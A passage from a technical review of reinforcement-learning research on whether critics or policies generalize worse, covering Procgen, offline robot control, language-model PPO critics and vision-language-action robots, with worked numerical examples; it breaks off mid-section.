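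But a critic can also have low stiffness without memorizing. Suppose a critic ignores the background and predicts 9.64 for both Ninja opening frames. The prediction is too low for the black level and too high for the blue one. Because the critic treats the two frames alike, its gradients for them point in opposite directions, and the stiffness is −1. Stiffness may therefore fall with more levels because similar frames have more varied values. Like update rank, stiffness also compares only states from the training levels. Agents trained on more levels generally do better on unseen ones, so a fall in stiffness doesn't imply that the agent generalizes worse.

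Moon and colleagues next tried value regularization, which discourages a critic from making large predictions. One version lowered the critic's discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995, and another penalized the squared prediction. Each raised PPG's average score by about 10 points on both training and unseen levels, on a scale where PPO scores 100. In BigFish, however, the predictions levelled off too early, and in most games they never reached the true values.

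Lowering the discount factor can make values more level-specific. In the two Ninja levels, it would widen the difference between the opening values from 0.25 to about 1.08. If level-specific values were the only problem, lowering the discount factor should hurt performance in games like Ninja. The average improvement across Procgen suggests that regularization also helps in some other way, although performance may still have dropped in some games.

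Moon and colleagues designed Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient (DCPG) to get the benefit without the lasting bias. Its policy and critic share a network. For 32 rounds, the algorithm updates the policy and penalizes any change in the critic's predictions. It then trains the critic on the data from all 32 rounds while penalizing any change in the policy. PPG also updates its critic in every round, which DCPG does not.

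The delay keeps DCPG's predictions below the true values early in training, but in most games they catch up later. The table shows average scores on the same scale, with PPO at 100.

| | DAAC | PPG | Separate DCPG | DCPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 104.4 | 136.7 | 147.5 | 148.9 |
| Unseen levels | 136.7 | 160.3 | 174.4 | 184.5 |

DAAC does worse here than in its original paper because Moon and colleagues used the same settings for every game. They found that reproducing its published scores required different settings for different games.

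Separate DCPG adds a second critic that trains in every round, as in PPG, and supplies the advantages. The delayed critic only shapes the features that the policy uses. On unseen levels, DCPG beat PPG by 24 points and Separate DCPG beat it by 14, so better features probably account for much of the improvement. Some of it also comes from learning the games better. In BigFish, DCPG raised the training score from PPG's 24.1 to 32.8 and the test score from 16.4 to 23.1, so the generalization gap grew slightly.

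DCPG had higher stiffness than PPG at every number of training levels in 12 of the 16 games. Moon and colleagues took this as evidence of less memorization, but the delay may raise stiffness even without reducing memorization. When nearly all predictions are too low, nearly all errors have the same sign, which makes the gradients more alike. The runs used to measure stiffness lasted only 8 million steps, so they covered the period when DCPG's predictions tend to be too low.

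The benchmark scores are stronger evidence than the stiffness results. They show that training a critic less often and on more data can help a policy on unseen levels, but not that temporal-difference learning was the original problem, since DCPG's targets still include the critic's own predictions. The gain could also come from the large, varied batches that Garcin and colleagues found important in PPG.

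### Testing critics on held-out data

In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) tested critics on transitions held out of training. They used variants of SAC to train simulated robots, with critics between 256 and 4,096 units wide. In a humanoid crawling task, wider critics had lower errors on both training and held-out transitions. For the narrowest critics, increasing the batch size lowered the training error, but the held-out error stopped falling or rose. Fu and colleagues call this TD-overfitting.

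To find the cause of TD-overfitting, Fu and colleagues trained a second critic to fit the first one's targets, without letting it influence those targets or the agent's behaviour. Whatever its width, the second critic had a higher held-out error when the first critic was narrow. When the first critic was wide, even a fairly narrow second critic could fit the targets well. They concluded that TD-overfitting is driven by poor targets, not by memorizing training values.

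This supports Lyle and colleagues' emphasis on targets but reverses part of their explanation. They argue that critics generalize badly because a training step on one state changes the predictions for other states too little. Fu and colleagues argue that in a small critic it changes them too much, so fitting some transitions spoils the predictions for others. Larger critics do better because they can fit some transitions without spoiling the other predictions.

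Both accounts may be right about different kinds of generalization. The held-out transitions came from the same tasks as the training data, so separating states more finely could improve predictions on those transitions and still hurt them in a new level. Fu and colleagues also measured error against the critic's own targets rather than the rewards the agent later collected. A critic that is too high by 1 everywhere has an error of 0.01 on this measure when $\gamma$ is 0.99, so the test barely detects the smooth errors that temporal-difference learning corrects last.

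*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical bound on a critic's error against its one-step targets. The bound has three terms: how well the output layer fits the stored data, how accurate the best possible output layer would be with the same features, and how far results on limited data carry over to the whole distribution. Good features reduce only the second term, so a critic that has them can still predict badly.

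The most direct way to test how the critic affects the policy is to remove the critic's predictions. *WCM* (2026) did this with Flow-SDE, a method for training robots that act on images and instructions. With the usual critic, performance in unfamiliar conditions first improved and then declined as training continued. *WCM* then fixed the value prediction at 0 for every observation. At similar performance in familiar conditions, robots trained this way did better in unfamiliar ones. The learned critic may therefore have contributed to the overfitting, but removing it can't show whether the cause was its training targets or the information it had to encode.

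## When is the policy the part that generalizes worse?

In Procgen, the critic seemed to be the bigger problem, because fitting its values pushed networks towards level-specific features. In simulated robot control, however, research on offline reinforcement learning has found that agents often have a useful value function but a policy that makes poor use of it.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded states, actions and rewards, and can't try anything out during training. The recordings may come from scripts or half-trained agents, so copying them isn't always good enough. Many methods learn a Q function from the data, then train a policy to choose actions with high Q, a step called policy extraction. This step is risky because Q is a guess for any action missing from the data, and the agent can't collect new experience to correct an overestimate.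 Extraction methods therefore balance choosing actions with high predicted values against staying close to the recorded ones.

Researchers usually blamed poor results in offline RL on the value function. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, considered two other possible causes: policy extraction that makes poor use of the value function, and a policy that fails in the states it encounters at deployment.

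### Three ways to extract a policy

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) copies the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a high advantage:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[e^{\alpha(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi(a|s)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset. With $\alpha = 0$, this is behavioural cloning, or plain imitation. DDPG+BC instead moves the policy's average action $\mu^\pi(s)$ directly towards higher Q, with a cloning term to hold it back:

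$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,\mu^\pi(s)) + \alpha\log\pi(a|s)\big]$$

In this formula, a larger $\alpha$ means more imitation. The third method, SfBC, never trains a policy on values. It samples $N$ actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest Q:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a\in\{a_1,\dots,a_N\}} Q(s,a)$$

Suppose a robot sets a throttle between −1 and 1. In one state, the data contains the settings 0 and 0.5 equally often, and the learned Q function is $-(a-0.8)^2$, which peaks at 0.8. If the policy is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, its average action is as follows.

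| Method | Average action |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.25 |
| AWR, $\alpha = 10$ | 0.498 |
| DDPG+BC, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.62 |
| DDPG+BC, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.77 |

AWR's average action is a weighted average of recorded actions, so no choice of $\alpha$ takes it past 0.5. SfBC would also pick 0.5 if the cloned policy proposed only the recorded settings. DDPG+BC can go further, which helps if Q's peak at 0.8 is real and hurts if it is an error. It could be an error because the data contains no setting above 0.5.

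### Data-scaling matrices

To find out whether the policy or the value function limits performance, Park and colleagues varied the amount of data for each independently and recorded the performance of each combination in a data-scaling matrix. The bottleneck is whichever of the two improves performance more when it gets more data.

This works because the chosen methods learn the value function without the policy, so one value function can be used to train many policies. SARSA estimates the value of the behaviour in the dataset. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is meant to estimate the value of the best behaviour that the data supports. It fits V to Q with a squared error that counts more when V is too low. If two equally common actions have Q-values of 0 and 10, and an error counts nine times as much when V is too low as when it is too high, V is 9 instead of the mean of 5. Contrastive RL estimates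 how likely the agent is to reach a given goal.

The matrices cover eight environments and 15,488 training runs. In most of the matrices, the extraction method mattered more than how the value function was trained. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of environment and value method, counting scores within 5% of the best as a match. The table shows some results, averaged over each whole matrix. Scores are comparable only within a row.

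| Task and value method | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, exploratory data (IQL) | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Running robot, exploratory data (IQL) | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, any goal (contrastive RL) | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, one goal (IQL) | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Robot arm acting from images (IQL) | 23 | 20 | 14 |

AWR won clearly only on the robot arm. In the maze with one goal, the value function was the main limit on performance, and all three extraction methods scored 0 when SARSA replaced IQL.

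With AWR, more policy data always helped, which suggests that it wasn't using all the information in the value function. One reason is the limited range of actions, as in the throttle example. Another is that a few recordings can dominate training, since a weight of $e^{10}$ is about 3,000 times a weight of $e^2$. On the smallest maze dataset, AWR overfitted severely when it weighted high advantages heavily. The weights are always positive, so AWR raises the probability of bad recorded actions as well as good ones. If every state occurs only once in the data, a flexible enough network can fit all the recorded actions, and the weights make no difference.

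These are faults of the training objective, and they would make a policy perform worse even in familiar states. The matrices therefore show that the policy often limits performance, but not that it generalizes worse than the critic.

### Where the policy makes its errors

For generalization, Park and colleagues compared each policy with an expert policy $\pi^*$ and measured the average squared difference between their actions:

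$$\text{error}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s))^2\big]$$

The set of states $d$ determines which error this measures. Training error uses the states in the training data, and validation error uses recorded trajectories held out of training. Evaluation error uses the states the policy itself reaches, which may be unlike any in the recordings. A small mistake can take a robot to a slightly unfamiliar position, where it makes a larger mistake that takes it further from the recorded states.

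They then let agents trained offline with IQL continue training online in six tasks, including mazes, a kitchen and a robot hand. In many of these tasks, the evaluation error fell while the training and validation errors stayed flat. Evaluation error was also the best predictor of performance. The offline policies seem to have already learned about as much as they could in familiar states, and to have failed mainly in unfamiliar states that their own actions led to.

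But online training also updates the critic, so some of the improvement may have come from better values in the new states, which then trained a better policy. The experiment locates the policy's errors but can't show whether the policy alone caused them.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that squared error is also an imperfect measure, because very different actions can be equally good. For example, if a robot is in a circular corridor 20 metres around, with the goal 9.9 metres away clockwise and 10.1 metres anticlockwise, the best action is +1 (full speed clockwise). A policy that outputs −1 has a squared error of 4 even though it travels only 0.2 metres further, while a policy that outputs 0 never reaches the goal but has a squared error of only 1.

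The corridor also shows how a policy can be harder to generalize than a value function. The distance to the goal changes gradually all the way around, but the best action flips from +1 to −1 at the point opposite the goal. A network that interpolates smoothly will approximate the distance well but may output something near 0 where the robot must choose a direction.

In a smaller experiment, Park and colleagues trained cloned policies to reach goals in a maze, encoding the robot's position either as plain coordinates or as 32 smooth step functions for each coordinate. Both encodings contain the same information. Training and validation errors were nearly identical, but the second encoding gave a much lower evaluation error and better performance. Because no value function was involved, this is clear evidence that the policy's own generalization can limit an agent.

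The choice of data had a similar effect. In a maze task and a robot-hand task, agents generally did better when trained on data recorded with more random noise in the expert's actions. The noise made the recorded actions worse, but the data covered more of the states that the agents later reached.

### Consulting the critic during the test

If the policy errs in unfamiliar states, the critic may still be able to improve its actions there. The first of two remedies that Park and colleagues proposed is on-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX). The policy picks an action as usual, and the program then shifts it in the direction in which the frozen Q function rises fastest:

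$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

OPEX takes one extra line of code and changes no weights but, unlike an ordinary frozen agent, an agent using it needs its critic in order to act. The other remedy, test-time training, keeps updating the policy on a mixture of recorded states and states from the test:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D\,\cup\,p^\pi}\big[Q(s,\mu^\pi(s)) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi^{\text{off}}\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

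Here $p^\pi$ is the distribution of states the agent visits, and $\pi^{\text{off}}$ is the policy from offline training. The Q function stays fixed, and the KL term limits how far the policy can move. Across eight tasks, both remedies often performed substantially better than ordinary IQL and SfBC.

The gains show that the critic has usable information in states where the policy errs, but they don't measure how accurate the critic is in those states. In the throttle example, suppose the policy outputs 0.6 in a new state, the best setting is 0.8, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

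| Learned Q | Highest value at | Action after OPEX |
|---|---|---|
| $-(a-0.8)^2$ (correct) | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| $-(a-0.8)^2 + 50$ | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| $-(a-1.5)^2$ | 1.5 | 0.78 |

The second critic overestimates every action by 50 and helps exactly as much as the correct one. The third is wrong about which setting is best but happens to help the most, because a single step from 0.6 stops short of its false peak. OPEX only needs the critic's slope at the policy's own action to point roughly the right way. These experiments did not compare the critic's predictions in those states with the returns that followed, so they don't show how well the critic generalizes.

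The policies in this comparison came from AWR, which underuses the value function even in familiar states. OPEX can push an action beyond the recorded range in any state, so some of its benefit may come from making up for a poor extraction method rather than from helping in unfamiliar states. Starting from DDPG+BC policies, or applying OPEX only in states that resemble the training data, would help separate the two effects.

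### Follow-ups in 2026

Several research groups have since used the critic at test time instead of using it to train the policy. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) took this the furthest in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy purely by imitation, froze it, and used a separately trained critic to choose among the actions it proposed. With an IQL critic, this raised the average success rate across 30 goal-reaching tasks from 47.9% to 68.5%. A plain Q-learning critic, which has no special protection against overestimating unfamiliar actions, also worked well.

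The critic can be this crude because it only has to rank the proposals. For any strictly increasing function $h$, choosing the highest $h(Q)$ gives the same action as choosing the highest $Q$. A critic could therefore be wrong about every value and still always pick the best proposal.

Lin and colleagues also measured how training on a critic's values moves a policy away from the data. They defined a region containing about 95% of the actions of a policy trained by imitation. After further training, 6.8% of that policy's actions fell outside the region, compared with 31.3% for a policy trained with advantage weights and 16.8% for one trained to maximize Q while staying near the data. The actions outside the region tended to have high critic values. This suggests that the policy generalizes badly because it has followed the critic's errors, a joint failure that is hard to assign to either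 the policy or the critic.

Lin and colleagues' remedy is close to SfBC, which usually lost to DDPG+BC in Park and colleagues' 2024 experiments. The type of policy may explain the different results. Park and colleagues used bell-curve policies, which can't represent two separate clusters of good actions. Lin and colleagues used a flow policy, which refines random noise into an action over several steps and can therefore propose quite different actions in the same state.

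Others have developed OPEX's idea of adjusting actions with the critic's gradient. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the gradient at every refinement step of a flow policy. With the same critic throughout, this did significantly better on 20 manipulation tasks than adjusting the finished action, as OPEX does. It also beat choosing the best of four proposals. Choosing the best of 16 did slightly better but used far more compute. *QPILOTS* (2026) also steers flow policies with Q at test time, citing the evidence that extraction and test-time generalization can limit offline agents.

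The critic's quality still matters even when the policy is the more obvious weakness. When Zhou and colleagues computed the gradient on half-refined actions, which the critic had never trained on, the resulting actions had higher Q-values than those from any other gradient method but performed poorly. Replacing the IQL critic with a better one improved results considerably.

### Long tasks bring the critic's errors back

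The 2024 results did not show what would happen once the policy was no longer the obvious limit. A follow-up paper, *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025), used more expressive policies and up to a billion recorded transitions per task, and removed test goals that might require generalization beyond the data. Standard methods still failed to master any of four long, difficult tasks, and all scored zero when a robot arm had to rearrange eight cubes.

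They traced part of the failure to temporal-difference learning, using a task that works like a combination lock. The agent moves through a fixed sequence of states, and in each state one of two actions is correct and the other sends it back to the start. One critic learned from one-step targets and another from targets that added up 64 steps of reward. Both fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step critic was much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the goal.

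A lock with 512 states takes about 512 one-step updates to carry information from the end to the start. If every target adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the total error is about 51. With 64-step targets, it takes eight updates and the error is 0.8. Larger networks helped little or not at all, while longer steps substantially improved results on many of the robot tasks.

Long tasks are difficult for the policy as well as the value function. Even with perfect values, the policy must learn which immediate action leads towards a distant goal, which in a maze depends on the whole layout. Park and colleagues split the policy into one part that chooses a nearby subgoal and another that moves towards it. On some tasks, this significantly improved performance even for pure imitation, which uses no value function. Only methods that shortened the task for both the policy and the critic made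 real progress on all four tasks.

### Why Procgen gives a different picture

The offline control experiments and the Procgen experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Procgen with PPO | Offline control |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 15 separate choices | Continuous |
| Critic | V, which rates states | Q, which rates actions |
| Unfamiliar situations | New levels | States that the agent drifts into |
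| Observation | Image, often of part of the level | Mostly the robot's full state |
| Experience | New data every round | Fixed dataset |

What the agent observes probably matters most for the critic. A robot that receives its exact position in a maze doesn't need level-specific cues like those the critic used in Ninja. Whether the critic can help at test time depends on its type. PPO's V doesn't rank the actions in a state, so OPEX and reranking can't use it without a way to predict the next state.

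*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You et al., 2024) removed one of these differences by training on fixed datasets, recorded from PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game. It compared behavioural cloning with methods that learn values, including IQL. Cloning did best on unseen levels, even when half the data came from a PPO agent that scored only half as well as the expert. When training and testing used the same single level and such mixed data, the value-based methods matched or beat cloning in most games.

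On the mixed data, cloning was ahead on the training levels too, and all the methods had similar generalization gaps on average. So the value-based methods had trouble learning from many levels at once, rather than trouble transferring what they had learned to new levels.

An experiment with discrete actions and new situations shows how much test performance depends on whether the policy or the value function chooses the actions. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, used the simulated arm from the earlier distillation experiments, with nine possible actions. They collected data at one shoulder angle and tested at 100 others. In training, they either added copies of the data rotated by 90 degrees or trained the networks to give the same outputs for rotated observations. The table shows the range of IQL's test returns across four versions of this rotation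 technique.

| Recorded behaviour | No rotations | Critic only | Policy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.49–0.55 | 0.94–0.99 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.67–0.96 |
| Partly random | 0.32 | 0.30–0.32 | 0.59–0.85 |

A critic's ability to generalize doesn't help if the policy never uses the critic in the new situation. Training the critic to handle rotations made almost no difference, because the policy had a separate network, learned from the critic's values only on the original recordings, and ran without the critic in the test. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), by contrast, here acts by picking the action with the highest Q-value. With expert data, training its Q function to handle rotations raised the test return from 0.54 to between 0.88 and 0.96.

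Weltevrede and colleagues also showed that a Q function can generalize well even when its values are badly wrong. They trained networks on Q-values after lowering the value of every action except the best by a fixed amount. The test return was 0.76 when the reduction was 0.01, and rose to 0.99 when it was 10, about ten times the largest possible return. The larger reduction widened the gap between the best action and the others, so small errors at new angles no longer changed which action was chosen. When the reductions instead varied misleadingly with the training angle, up to a maximum of 1, the networks still behaved perfectly in training but had a test return of only 0.68.

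## How do critics generalize in language models and robots?

Most of the agents discussed so far were small networks trained from scratch on one game or robot task. Language models and the newest robot policies are extensively pretrained, so their critics might start with features that already work in new situations.

In a language model, the policy is the model itself. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). For mathematics problems, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The value of a partial answer is then the probability that the model will finish it correctly. In PPO, the critic is another copy of the model that predicts a value for each token, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

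Researchers can check such a critic directly by stopping an answer partway, having the model finish it many times, and counting how often the model succeeds. They can then measure the critic's errors separately from its effect on the policy.

### Training without a critic

Many methods for training language models don't use a learned critic. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, explain that an accurate critic is difficult to train at this scale and takes a lot of computation. They estimate that a round of training without a critic takes about 60% as much computation as a round of PPO.

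The usual replacement is to sample several answers to the same prompt and compare their rewards. If answer $i$ earns $r_i$, two popular methods, GRPO and RLOO, score it as follows:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}, \qquad \hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \text{mean}_{j\neq i}(r_j)$$

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, while RLOO gives +0.86 and −0.29. The group's average reward estimates the prompt's value from answers to that same prompt, so the estimate doesn't have to generalize from other prompts.

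The drawback is that every token in an answer gets the same score. If an answer contains nine correct steps and then a fatal error, training makes all ten less likely. With a critic, training could penalize the error specifically, provided that the critic's prediction drops there. VinePPO instead samples new continuations from many points in each answer, but Shan and colleagues estimate that it needs 4.3 times as much computation per round as PPO.

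It isn't clear whether PPO, which trains a critic, or GRPO, which doesn't, produces policies that generalize better. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of the Qwen3 language model on mathematics and tested them on three benchmarks outside mathematics, including science questions. The smaller model averaged higher after GRPO (65.6%) than after PPO (62.8%), but the larger model averaged higher after PPO (67.6%) than after GRPO (65.2%).

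### Critics that miss the mistake

With no discounting and $\lambda = 1$, the advantage of a token is the final reward minus the critic's prediction. The difference between two neighbouring tokens' advantages therefore depends only on how the prediction changes:

$$\hat A_t - \hat A_{t+1} = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Wang and colleagues tested whether PPO critics get the direction of these changes right. They took 64 training problems, sampled eight answers to each from the current policy, and estimated the true value at nine points in every answer by sampling 128 continuations from each point. When the model wrongly stated in one answer that an equation had only one solution, the estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Across all the answers, the critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, no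 better than chance.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call a related problem "value flattening". During training, their PPO critic became better at distinguishing answers that would succeed from those that would fail, but its predictions varied less within each answer, even where the true value changed sharply.

They trace part of this to the critic's loss. Every token in an answer has the same target, the final reward $R$. If $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average prediction over the answer's $T$ tokens, then

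$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The last term penalizes any variation within the answer. For a correct answer, predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have a loss of 0.31, while a constant 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Neighbouring tokens also share nearly all their preceding text, so they produce similar gradients, which pushes their predictions closer together.

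Even with the penalty, the loss averaged over enough answers is lowest when each prediction equals the true probability of success, so the penalty does not make flat predictions optimal. Flattening is more likely to come from limited data, which lets a critic reduce its loss by recognizing an answer and predicting its outcome at every token.

Li and colleagues also found that the critic's predictions were smoother and less accurate in larger versions of FrozenLake, a grid maze with holes. They kept the training settings fixed as the maze grew, so the critic probably also had less training on each square.

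Value flattening is almost the opposite of what Lyle and colleagues described in game-playing critics, which fitted abrupt differences between states first. Their explanation depends on targets that contain the critic's own predictions, so it doesn't apply to these language-model experiments, where $\lambda = 1$ removes those predictions from the targets.

To reduce flattening, Li and colleagues applied the critic's loss at only three well-separated positions in each answer. The squared error, measured after removing each answer's average, fell by 36% at the point 30% of the way through the answer, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%. The policy also improved on mathematics and on reasoning tasks from outside the training distribution.

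Wang and colleagues changed the critic's output instead. If $V$ is the probability of success, the odds of success are $V/(1-V)$. By Bayes' rule, each new token multiplies these odds by its probability among answers that end up correct divided by its probability among answers that end up wrong. If the value is 0.5 and the next token is twice as common in correct answers, the odds go from 1 to 2 and the value rises to 0.67. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so their critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the total into a probability.

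When the policy was held fixed, this critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. The policies improved much more than this small difference would suggest. For the two model sizes, average mathematics scores were 7.0 and 8.4 points higher than with PPO, and scores on the other benchmarks were 4.1 and 2.1 points higher.

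Wang and colleagues also report that the signs of the advantages became 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate. Some of this gain may simply come from limiting the new critic's predictions to between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary critic can go above or below that range. If the reward is 0 or 1, any prediction within the range gives the advantage the right sign, unless the program rescales the advantages first. Limiting an ordinary critic to the same range and training it with the same loss improved the policy, but less than the full method did.

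One of their tests measured generalization directly, using answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that they used only for testing. The new critic's predictions were closer to the true values than the PPO critic's at every position tested, but its errors grew towards the end of the answer.

### A critic that reasons before it predicts

Choosing a token and predicting success can require different amounts of computation. A model can work through a problem over thousands of tokens, but an ordinary critic has to predict the outcome in a single pass. Shan and colleagues point to theoretical work showing that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some value functions are too complex to compute in one pass. The proof covers specially constructed problems and the value of the best possible policy, so it doesn't show that a critic for ordinary mathematics has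 this limit.

The alternative is a generative critic, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a value. The program divides each answer into segments of about 120 tokens. For each segment, the critic receives the problem, the partial answer, and the policy's size and recent average success rate. It writes about 300 tokens of analysis and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10 to get the prediction $\hat v$.

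The critic first learns to imitate analyses written by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then trains it with a reward of $1-(r-\hat v)^2$, where $r$ is the policy's actual reward and $\hat v$ is the critic's prediction. If the answer is correct ($r=1$), a prediction of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.96 and a prediction of 0.3 gets 0.51.

To compare the two kinds of critic, Shan and colleagues froze the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success. Critics that output a number directly had about the same error at every size, and their errors varied a lot between random seeds. Generative critics had lower errors at every size, and the larger ones were more accurate.

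They then tested both kinds on problems increasingly unlike the training set, DeepScaleR. The table shows the average squared error.

| Test problems | Difference from training | Number-output critic | Generative critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH500, easier mathematics | Mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024, harder mathematics | Moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
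| GPQA, science questions | High | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

These errors measure the critics' own generalization, because the policy was the same throughout. The generative critic's lead was larger on all three unfamiliar datasets than on the familiar one.

However, the errors do not rise steadily with distance from the training problems. The number-output critic even had a lower error on AIME and GPQA than on DeepScaleR, probably because some datasets are easier to predict. If the policy solves a fraction $p$ of the problems, a critic that always predicts $p$ has an error of at most $p(1-p)$. Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 8.2% on AIME 2024 and 54.3% on MATH500 for the same starting model, which would put these limits at about 0.075 and 0.248. A critic can therefore get a fairly low error on AIME by predicting failure nearly every time. Comparing two critics on the same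 dataset is safer than comparing one critic across datasets, although a comparison on AIME 2024 relies on only 30 problems.

Shan and colleagues also tested whether the critics could identify the best of several possible next segments. With eight candidates, the generative critic chose correctly 33.2% of the time and the number-output critic 20.4%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

The effect on the policy was smaller. After training, the policy with the generative critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks. The averages for three runs of PPO with a pretrained critic that outputs a number ranged from 50.4% to 51.2%, and those for three runs of GRPO ranged from 49.5% to 50.2%. Each round with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as a round of PPO.

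### When the policy moves on

A value function describes one policy, so a critic can become outdated even if the problems stay the same. Suppose a model learns to solve a type of problem 60% of the time, but its critic still predicts 0.3. Correct answers then score +0.7 instead of +0.4, and wrong answers score −0.3 instead of −0.6. The average score is +0.3 when it should be zero. Training would reinforce correct answers too strongly and discourage wrong ones too weakly.

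In PPO, the critic keeps training alongside the policy, so it becomes outdated only if it learns too slowly. Shan and colleagues argue that this happens to number-output critics, which helped the policy less as training continued. They cite the dataset comparison to support this, but that experiment tested both critics on new problems with the original policy, not on familiar problems with a changed policy.

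The generative critic's prompt includes the policy's recent success rate, which gives it one way to adjust to a changing policy without changing its weights. Leaving out the information about the policy raised the critic's error from 0.051 to 0.058. That test also used a frozen policy, so it shows that the information is useful but not that it keeps the critic accurate as the policy changes.

Wang and colleagues' measurements at successive checkpoints are closer to a direct test, since each used answers from the policy at that point in training. The PPO critic did become worse at predicting the direction of change, but its accuracy had been close to chance from the beginning, so it had little room to fall. The critic that Li and colleagues studied became better at telling good answers from bad ones over the same kind of training, so these critics don't seem to have gone stale in every respect.

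### What robot success rates reveal about critics

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They learn from large collections of images, text and recorded robot motion before reinforcement learning begins. The critic can be much smaller, and in one widely used implementation it is a three-layer network that receives the pretrained model's features.

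Much of the evidence on generalization, including the next two results, concerns only the policy and doesn't show how accurate a critic was. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduced an experiment in which policies trained with reinforcement learning succeeded about 75% of the time in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 55% for policies trained on demonstrations. *π_RL* (2025) found that improvements from reinforcement learning carried over to changed surroundings but not to different manipulation tasks.

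Fixing the value at zero in the *WCM* experiments with Flow-SDE helped robots in unfamiliar conditions, which is evidence about the critic's effect on the policy. But fixing the value at zero also changes what the policy learns from. The robot earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, so without a critic every action in a failed attempt scores zero, unless the program rescales the scores. The policy then learns only from its successes. The better results could come from this change as well as from removing an overfitted critic.

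*WCM* proposes the World Critic Model, which receives several recent camera frames and learns to predict both the value and the next frame's features. The table gives success rates for two pretrained models in ManiSkill, a robot simulator.

| Pretrained model | Training | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Flow-SDE, ordinary critic | 90.9% | 49.3% |
| π0.5 | Flow-SDE, World Critic Model | 91.9% | 64.4% |
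| OpenVLA-OFT | GRPO, no critic | 94.1% | 60.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | PPO, ordinary critic | 97.7% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | PPO, World Critic Model | 99.0% | 77.9% |

The new critic helped π0.5 by 15 points in unfamiliar conditions but made almost no difference in familiar ones. Changing how heavily training weighted the prediction of future features moved success by up to 10.6 points in unfamiliar conditions, but by only 2.7 in familiar ones. For OpenVLA-OFT, the ordinary critic did nearly as well as the new one, and both did much better than GRPO. So a learned critic doesn't always harm generalization in robots, even though the zero-value experiment suggests it can.

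On a real robot, a critic that took a single frame as input seems to have learned a misleading cue. When the robot folded cloth or towels, its gripper tended to push into the table until the motors stalled. *WCM* attributes this to the gripper usually being at table height when it grasps successfully. The critic couldn't distinguish helpful contact with the table from unhelpful contact using a single image.

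*WCM* also examined the critics' predictions in unfamiliar scenes, at 1,000 positions within the robot's reach. The ordinary critic distinguished less between positions and gave a few of them extremely high or low values. The World Critic Model had fewer such outliers. These results concern the critics' own generalization, but they don't show which predictions were accurate, because the true values weren't available.

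### Reusing a robot's critic on new objects

When a frozen policy proposes actions and a critic chooses among them, a change in success comes from how the critic ranks them. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) used this approach with π0.5 in a simulator where a robot picks up household objects. At each step, the policy proposed 32 short sequences of movements, and the robot carried out the one to which the critic gave the highest Q-value.

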